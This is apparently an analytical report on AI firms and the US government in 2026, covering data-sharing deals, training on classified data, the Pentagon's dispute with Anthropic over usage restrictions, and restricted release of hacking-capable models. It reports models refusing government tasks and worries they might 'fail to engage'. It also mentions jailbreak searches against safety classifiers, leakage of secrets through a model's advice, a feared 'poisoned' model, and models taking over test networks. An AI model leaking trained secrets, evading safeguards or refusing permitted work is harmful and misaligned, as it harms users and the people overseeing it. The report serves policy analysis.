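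The order mentions cooperative research and development agreements, which can be quite exclusive. Under US law, a company that signs one with a federal laboratory can choose an exclusive licence, within an agreed field, to inventions that the laboratory's staff make under the agreement. The laboratory can also withhold some of the results from the public for up to five years. A company could therefore end up with a protected product, though the government would still hold the original data and could offer it to others.

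Companies mainly contribute computing power and tools. The department set up a Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026, and 11 partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits in October, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, which together make up 71 per cent of the total. The other eight partners, including Anthropic and Google, promised the remaining $700 million. The total is close to the $2.6 billion that a federal task force wanted for six years of the National AI Research Resource. But a company that values its credits at its own list price may spend much less than that to provide them.

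Donating credits does not by itself entitle a company to train on federal data, but it may benefit the company in other ways. Scientists who build their work around its tools will find it harder to switch to another company's. If the agreements allow, the company could also learn from how scientists use its models. The GSA bans this, but its ban would not apply to an agreement that the Department of Energy made itself.

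Companies are also closely involved in the research. Large teams needed a private partner to apply for funding from a $293 million programme. In the first 278 team awards, companies outnumbered every other kind of participant, including universities and national laboratories.

The mission also built an open-weight model, Genesis-Science-1, with the American developer Arcee, so companies outside the consortium can use it too. But publishing a model's weights gives companies much wider access to the model than to its training data, because they can't recover all the data from the weights and train a different model from scratch.

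### Training on classified data

In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing a plan to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relays the account a defence official gave MIT Technology Review. Some companies' models already ran on classified networks, where they could read secret documents and answer questions about them. Under the plan, training on documents such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would change the models' weights.

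A company would place a copy of its model in an accredited data centre, where the training would happen. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Before using any classified data, the Pentagon intended to test how well the models performed with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

Secret data is easier to protect when a model retrieves it than when the model is trained on it. A retrieval system can check a user's clearance before it fetches a document. Training removes that check because the weights blend what the model has learned from every document, and nobody can simply disable the part that came from one report.

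The model might repeat a secret passage word for word, especially if it was trained on the passage many times, as often happens with small collections. A filter could catch some of these cases, but a model can also reveal a secret through its advice. Suppose it has learned where a submarine patrols, and an officer who isn't cleared to know this asks for the best route for a supply ship. If every route the model suggests avoids the same patch of sea, the officer can work out that something is there, even though the answer contains no classified words.

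The safest solution is to let people use the model only if they have clearance for all the data it was trained on, but that might exclude most of the people it was meant to help. The Pentagon could instead train a separate version for each group of people with the same clearances. This soon becomes impractical, because secrets are divided by subject and a person may have clearance for any combination of subjects. Three subjects give seven combinations, and ten give 1,023.

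A company could instead train one small add-on, such as a LoRA adapter, for each subject and load only those that match the user's clearance. Ten subjects would then require ten training runs instead of 1,023. However, the add-ons might not work well together, and each could still leak information between people who are cleared for the same subject but need different parts of it.

The company's commercial products would probably gain little from the secret data, because the training changes a copy of the model that would have to stay on secure networks. Staff might still learn which training methods work on intelligence reports and use that knowledge in other projects. The company would also have an advantage in competing for the next contract, because the Pentagon would have to repeat the training to use another company's model, although it would also have to repeat much of it for the same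 company's next model.

### One set of fusion records, three ways to share it

Fusion energy is one of the priority fields in the Genesis Mission order, and most companies cannot afford to repeat fusion experiments. Suppose a national laboratory has records of 10,000 experiments. Each record contains sensor readings and a note of whether the plasma, the hot gas inside the machine, suddenly escaped control. A model trained on these records could warn operators early enough to prevent damage. The laboratory could offer the records to one firm or to twenty, or it could train a model itself and publish the weights.

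The free-entry formula used earlier for AI developers gives a rough idea of who would benefit. Assume that only firms with the records can make the warning software, that the market size *K* is $400 million and that each firm spends $5 million to develop a product. With *n* firms in the market, each earns K/(n + 1)² before that cost. The customers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay:

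customers' gain = Kn² / (2(n + 1)²)

The figures below are illustrative, in millions of dollars.

| Who gets the records | Firms that make a product | Firms' combined profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 1 | 95 | 50 |
| Twenty firms | 7 | 9 | 153 |
| Nobody, but the laboratory publishes a model | Anyone | About 0 | 200 |

Under an exclusive deal, one firm gets most of the money. It also keeps the trained weights and the engineers who know how to use the records, so the laboratory would have to start again with another firm if their relationship broke down.

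Offering the records to twenty firms moves most of the benefit to customers, even though only seven would use them, because an eighth would earn $4.9 million, slightly less than its costs. The firms with the most computing power would probably benefit more, because they can use the records in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. The laboratory would also have to choose the twenty, and the firm ranked twenty-first would be no better off than under an exclusive deal.

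If the model is public, users pay only the cost of running the software, and the laboratory pays the $5 million. Large AI companies, universities and small manufacturers can all use the model. The laboratory still holds the records, so everyone depends on it for a new version when better base models appear. Foreign competitors can also download the weights, and the law may forbid publication if some of the records are relevant to weapons.

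Even an exclusive deal would give the firm much less under terms like the GSA's than if it could reuse the data. The firm would have to delete the records and the fine-tuned weights when the contract ended, and it could not sell the software to anyone else without special permission. In a secure enclave like the Pentagon's, the trained copy would have to stay inside. The right to reuse the data therefore matters at least as much as the number of firms that receive it.

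The case for an exclusive deal gets stronger as development costs rise. If the product cost $60 million to develop, a single firm would make $40 million, but two competing firms would lose about $16 million each. A firm might then refuse to start without some protection from competitors. The laboratory could offer it exclusive use for a few years and ask for a copy of the trained weights in return.

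## How does a company gain or lose the government's trust?

Officials must approve the system a model runs on before a company can train the model on secret records, or even sell most agencies a chatbot. For classified work, they must also clear the company and the people involved. These checks are meant to show that a supplier can keep data safe. Anthropic passed them, but the Pentagon excluded it in 2026 after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose.

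### How a company gets approved

Most AI suppliers start with FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which covers cloud services that hold unclassified federal data. A service falls into a low, moderate or high category depending on how much harm a breach could do. On the traditional route, the company documents how it meets a long list of security requirements, such as encryption and access logs, and pays an independent assessor to test whether it meets them. An agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The company must keep looking for weaknesses and reporting them for as long as it sells the service.

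The Pentagon has its own scale of impact levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and level 6 covers information classified as secret. Top-secret networks need separate approval.

For classified work, the company also needs a facility clearance, and a government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it for one. Investigators then examine its owners, foreign ties and senior managers. Employees who will handle classified information need personal clearances, which in practice means they must be US citizens. This limits which employees AI laboratories can assign to the work, because they hire many of their researchers from abroad.

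Finally, the model needs approved hardware to run on. Few AI developers own a classified data centre, so they usually go through a cloud company or a defence contractor. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how this worked for Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers. Anthropic handed the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. The cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new version before anyone used it in operations, and Anthropic could not see what users typed.

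Anthropic's top-secret facility clearance took 18 months. In June 2025 Claude also received authorisation at FedRAMP's high level and at impact levels 4 and 5.

Several of these steps favour large firms. An assessor or a secure room costs much the same whether the contract is worth $1 million or $200 million. A newcomer may also struggle to find a sponsor, because an agency has little reason to vouch for a product its staff have never been able to try on classified work. Renting space in an approved cloud is cheaper than building a secure data centre, but it makes the developer more dependent on the big cloud companies.

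Waiting is expensive for a start-up too, though Google could easily afford it. If a start-up spends $1 million a month on engineers with clearances before it can charge for any classified work, an 18-month wait would cost it $18 million and a three-month wait $3 million.

Newer entrants report that getting onto secret and top-secret networks now takes less than three months, down from 18 months or more. If so, early suppliers have lost much of their head start. But the Pentagon was eager to bring these companies in, so the process may still be slow for a start-up that no agency is seeking.

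### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The companies were to develop military prototypes of their models for logistics, intelligence and "warfighting", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on contract records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

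Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed more than its public ones, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

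Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without supervision. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, it may be lawful to collect someone's purchases, posts and movements separately, but an AI system could combine these records for millions of people at once.

The Pentagon held that the law and military commanders set the limits on military operations, and that a supplier should not add its own. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later testified that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is right, the Pentagon's objection was serious, because a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But Lin found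 no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond the restrictions in its usage policy.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. The Pentagon therefore wanted the same term from Anthropic's competitors as from Anthropic.

Records obtained by The Intercept suggest that the Pentagon wanted still more from OpenAI. One document, labelled P00003, contains a clause calling for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". On 6 February OpenAI and the government signed a separate document agreeing to a contract revision with that label. OpenAI said that the clause came from an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the final contract does not include it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that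 P00003 was one, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. It is therefore unclear what OpenAI signed. But even by OpenAI's account the Pentagon proposed the clause, so it was worried about refusals by OpenAI's models as well as Claude's.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

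Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and went further, forbidding any company that does business with the US military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

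### Two laws and two rulings

The label "supply chain risk" normally refers to something like a foreign supplier hiding a back door in a router. On 3 March Hegseth formally applied it to Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
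| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
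| In force in early December | No | Yes |

The difference in wording largely explains the opposite results. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority counted this as manipulating a product's design. It had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that only the company's actions matter under FASCSA. The judges also had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco ruling, because § 3252 is narrower.

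MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas's main practical worry was that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage". Officials were also unsure whether Anthropic objected to Claude's use in a military operation, because one of its executives had asked a Pentagon contractor about it. Amodei told them before the designation that the company did not object.

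Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and should cover only subversion or deception. Otherwise, a contractor that openly insists on a lawful restriction must give in or risk being called a national security threat. Her reading fits the surrounding verbs better. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" in this law but "an adversary" in the older one, which suggests it wanted to cover more than enemies.

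National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the majority's reading could cover a software company that can cut off nonpaying customers or send updates. Most suppliers of online software can do both.

Lin's ruling is most damaging to the Pentagon on the facts. Michael's four-page memorandum supporting the designation warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and nobody rebutted this. The government then argued instead that the real danger was a future version that Anthropic had secretly "poisoned". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the D.C. Circuit still found it sufficient for the designation that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

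That theory has some basis, because no test can cover every situation in which a model might refuse, but it applies to every AI developer. The government conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

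Both laws also require the government to find that no less intrusive measure would be enough. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude. The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over the delay and expense of checking each system separately. Lin found no sign that anyone had considered alternatives. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules, which required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

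### Was it punishment for speaking out?

On free speech, the two courts agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety and that the government had harmed the company, but they disagreed about why it had done so.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Katsas relied on the order of events. During the years that Anthropic campaigned for limits on AI, the Pentagon gave it a contract and tried to expand the relationship. The talks continued even after Amodei published an essay in January calling for safeguards on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term.

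Lin replied, in effect, that the restrictions were not new either. They had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic its clearances. The threat of a designation came only after newspapers had reported the disagreement. In his memorandum, Michael blamed the higher risk partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and in his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "Silicon Valley ideology".

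The record is not enough to fully separate the two explanations. Anthropic spoke out for years without a final refusal and was not punished. It also refused the Pentagon's terms for some months with little publicity and was not punished, but the deadline had not yet arrived. The punishment came after a refusal that was both final and public. Still, a contract dispute alone explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth told unrelated companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorised that order.

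Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are little evidence for a forecast. The full court had apparently not ruled by 5 December.

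So the FASCSA designation still stands. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but other agencies may buy it. Contractors don't always know which uses are forbidden. The prohibition covers use "as part of the performance of the contract", and National Law Review asks whether that includes, for example, a company-wide accounting tool built on Claude. Some contractors may stop using Anthropic's products altogether to be safe.

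### Who replaced Claude?

In May 2026, while both lawsuits were under way, the Pentagon reached agreements with seven companies to supply AI for its classified networks, and then added Oracle. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the work on Maven, a military data system made by Palantir, had moved months earlier.

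Michael said that users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok faster than both, though he had every reason to say so. Vincent also quotes an anonymous official who pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The systems explain more of that gap than the models do, because the official couldn't build AI agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. Even an agency with several approved models may get much less out of them than an ordinary customer does.

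On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, which doesn't rule out other uses. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays the interview, also cites a CNBC report that Claude supported US operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, so replacing a model evidently takes longer than excluding the company that made it.

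The Pentagon now depends less on any one developer. Michael said it had been "solely reliant on one model", which he called a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Not all eight agreements are with companies that train frontier models; Oracle, for example, trains none. The four contracts of 2025 show that the Pentagon wanted several suppliers before the dispute, so excluding Anthropic probably sped up a change that was already coming.

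An 18-month investigation cleared Anthropic with its usage restrictions in place. But Hegseth's January 2026 order requires every new AI contract to allow any lawful use, so good security is no longer enough to earn the government's trust. The Pentagon can choose among more models than before, while a developer that insists on its own limits is less likely to become a supplier.

### What did Anthropic lose?

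Anthropic told the court in San Francisco that the government's actions could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, including half or more of its defence-related business. More than a hundred corporate customers had contacted it with concerns about the designation. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

The company still did very well. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $50 million per half-year, compared with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering to date, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index. Parts of the government also stayed interested. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA had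 begun to use Anthropic's restricted Mythos model by spring.

So a developer can stay at the frontier without the Pentagon's trust, at least if it has plenty of other customers. This is useful evidence on whether trust produces capability, because the Pentagon withdrew its trust for reasons that had little to do with how good Claude was. But the evidence covers only nine months, and any advantage in military work that Anthropic's competitors might have gained from training models on classified data would take time to appear.

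The courts also spared Anthropic the harshest measure, Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with the company. Lin blocked it on 26 March, 27 days after Hegseth announced it. As worded, the ban would have applied to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all work for the US military and which Anthropic depends on for computing power and customers. If the ban had lasted and the cloud companies had obeyed it, Anthropic would have had great difficulty training or selling its models.

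A smaller company might not have got even that far. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation during the lawsuit, partly because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A start-up that depended on defence contracts could have gone bankrupt before the September ruling. A start-up that foresaw this risk would probably sign the Pentagon's terms.

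## Who may use the strongest models before everyone else?

Developers decide which customers may use their strongest models, just as the Pentagon decides which developers' models its staff may use. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered their newest models only to selected users, a practice called restricted release, because the models had become very good at breaking into computer systems. The US government soon wanted a say in who was selected. Developers also keep some models entirely in-house.

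### Why hold a model back?

A model that can find security flaws in software helps both the people who maintain the software and the people who want to attack it. The model's developer can't easily tell them apart, because a security tester and a criminal may type the same request. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders still have to write a fix and get every user to install it. A restricted release is meant to give defenders a head start.

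On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

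Some people suspected that restricting Mythos was a marketing stunt. InfoQ (2026) relays online comments that compared Mythos with GPT-2, an early model that OpenAI also withheld at first over safety concerns. The independent developer Simon Willison disagreed in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026). He thought the restriction sounded necessary because other models would soon have similar abilities.

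Anthropic released most of the capability two months later. On 9 June it launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for a small group, both built on the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards in general, and found none. But the UK institute AISI made progress towards one in a short test, so Anthropic had some reason to keep the unfiltered version for users it had vetted.

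The two-version release greatly reduced the advantage of being a selected user. For nine weeks, selected users had the best coding model Anthropic had made, while the public had no comparable model. Now they mainly gain access to functions that are blocked in the public version. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic reports 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6 per cent for the public Fable 5.2, and the two cost the same. The difference is much larger in cybersecurity. In Anthropic's cyberattack tests, its classifiers stopped the original Fable 5 from making any progress, at least when nobody tried to evade the classifiers.

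### How Anthropic vets applicants

Anthropic chose the first partners itself. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people.

Since October, organisations have been able to apply for Mythos through a standard process. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access.

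| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, and building the tools for them | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Maximum approved users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
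| Main evidence | Identity, a description of the work, secure logins | Also a record of security work, staff background checks and controlled devices | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| Who reviews the application | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and the US government |

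A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has a recognised accreditation or has recently been publicly credited with finding a flaw. If it has neither, it must have been registered as a business for at least a year and have two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. A new firm with talented staff can therefore qualify, but an established one will find the paperwork easier.

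Anthropic also considers where an applicant operates and whether anyone could force it to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI's programme includes defence and law enforcement organisations, so an applicant that one company turns away may have a better chance with the other.

Anthropic normally keeps approved users' Mythos prompts and responses for 30 days to check for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access. Existing Glasswing members moved into the top tier without a new review for current models, so companies invited in April still avoid a long application.

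Anthropic also lets some customers use Mythos indirectly. Since 21 August, its product Claude Security has used Mythos 5 to scan business customers' code and suggest patches. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that this is much safer than direct access, because a customer who receives only a list of flaws and patches can't ask the model to write an attack. A customer could still misuse a list of flaws in somebody else's code, so the product is meant only for code the customer owns.

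### OpenAI's broader programme

OpenAI faced the same problem but let in many more people. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April the company began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also offered the most thoroughly vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security tasks. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for objective criteria and says it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

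The programme is now part of Daybreak, a larger programme with two levels. Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's main models for common security work, while Daybreak Red offers specialised models for more sensitive jobs such as test attacks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September. That is about ten times as many as Anthropic had in Project Glasswing in June, although one organisation may have several workspaces and many Daybreak users have access only to Blue.

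OpenAI also promised $1 billion, mostly in subsidised access, training and support, to water companies, local governments, small banks and others that can't afford large security teams. It aimed for them to use the $1 billion within six months.

Many organisations will use these models only through a supplier. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners such as Accenture, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which can build the models into their own products and services. Their customers get the results without direct access to the models. This spreads the benefits quickly, but it also lets the partners sell something that security firms outside the programme can't match.

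OpenAI sometimes gives the same group access to ordinary releases shortly before everyone else. In August it delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, after safety tests found critical hacking abilities. In the meantime, it gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6. When Astra came out on 3 September, a limited set of Daybreak organisations got it first, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

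### What did the White House decide?

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government early access to new frontier models. Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* puts the review period at up to 30 days before wider release. Officials would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models to cover. The order expressly creates no licence requirement, but *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* (Vigliarolo, 2026) points out that it gives the government a say in which "trusted partners" get a model early.

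The government had intervened in two releases by the end of June. It imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models within days of their launch, and Anthropic suspended both. The Commerce Department had lifted the controls by mid-July. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI confirmed publicly that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites a report that the administration cleared the broad launch on 8 July, and regards this as government approval in practice.

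The evidence for a broader White House role is weaker. On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the administration was deciding which companies could use new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases, and said that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models.

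Later accounts of CNBC's report disagree about how far the change had gone. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) says that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists now required government approval. According to Mail.ru's *CNBC узнал о планах Белого дома регулировать доступ компаний к ИИ-моделям*, CNBC said only that the White House might get such a role through Gold Eagle, a new programme for finding and fixing security flaws. Mail.ru's more cautious account fits the public record better. But even if a government request is described as "voluntary", a company that has just lost a model to export controls may treat it as an order.

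The administration finished a framework for reviewing new models by its deadline of 1 August and didn't publish it, but showed it to selected technology companies. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) relays a Semafor report that the administration's conversations about the framework generally excluded smaller companies and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes companies eager to become "trusted partners" in a programme that outsiders didn't understand.

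The US government's role has become clearer since July. Anthropic's published rules now confirm that the government helps review applicants for Specialized Access, but they give it no such role in the two lower tiers. So there is good evidence that the government influences who gets the most dangerous functions, but much less evidence that it picks every early user.

On 3 December officials met six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had signed a separate AI accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they set dates for hiring outside auditors and improving internal controls. Those commitments don't cover who gets early access.

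### Does a head start help defenders?

The argument for restricted release holds only if the models are dangerous, defenders can use the extra time and attackers won't soon have something just as good. The evidence for the first condition is now strong. AISI tests models on simulated company networks, and in April Mythos Preview became the first model to beat its small, weakly defended one. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest network in every run they completed, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never had. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so price would stop very few attackers.

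The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users face. But the network was hardened and had no planted way in. The sceptics who compared Mythos with GPT-2 were right to ask for evidence in April, but these abilities would be hard to dismiss as marketing now.

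AISI's results can't show whether defenders use a head start well. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, or roughly 200 per partner. Anthropic said the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and repairing them. A company with 200 flaws that can repair 20 a week would need ten weeks, even if the model found them all on the first day, and its customers would then have to install the updates. A better model for finding flaws wouldn't help the company much, but one that also writes and tests repairs could.

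Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write a working attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. An attacker with a similar model could therefore strike almost anyone who hadn't yet installed the fix. Early access protects defenders only if they also install updates quickly.

The head start is probably short. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If open-weight models trailed Mythos Preview in cybersecurity by the four to seven months AISI estimated, one should have matched its April abilities between August and November. No company can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so withholding Mythos Preview itself would now protect very little.

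The release of Mythos 5.2, however, creates a new gap between vetted defenders and everyone else. It scored 76.3 per cent on one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, compared with 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Each big improvement renews the case for restriction. That case is strongest during the weeks or months when defenders have specific repairs to make, and it weakens as the restriction continues and other developers catch up.

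The number of defenders with access also matters. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Project Glasswing had about 200 members at the time. Those members maintain widely used software, so their repairs reach far more organisations, but a hospital with a badly configured network still has to fix it itself. OpenAI made a similar point in its cybersecurity plan, where it rejected both unrestricted release and a system confined to "a small number of selected organizations".

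### Who loses out?

Early users may gain a commercial advantage as well as better security. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, three of the best-known security companies, had early access from both developers. They were launch partners in Project Glasswing and are also Daybreak partners. In August Anthropic said it was working with its partners to build Mythos 5 into their products. In early October it still wasn't accepting general applications for products that customers would use themselves. It now accepts some defensive ones, but a company without an existing partnership had waited at least six weeks. Meanwhile, Anthropic was selling its own product, Claude Security, which included Mythos 5.

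Anthropic can reply that giving access to firms with many customers is the quickest way to protect many people, and that it can watch a few partners more closely than hundreds. These are reasonable grounds for choosing those firms first, but not for keeping competitors out once they can meet the same security requirements.

The effect on open-source developers depends on what they develop. People who maintain ordinary open-source software have received quite a lot of help. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, and Anthropic later set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for projects that repair such software. Developers of open-weight AI models have a harder problem. They can give selected defenders a model early, but once they publish the weights, they can't restrict the model's dangerous functions to vetted users. Rules for reviewing new models affect these developers at least as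 much as they affect the large closed developers, yet most of them apparently couldn't read the government's framework before it took effect.

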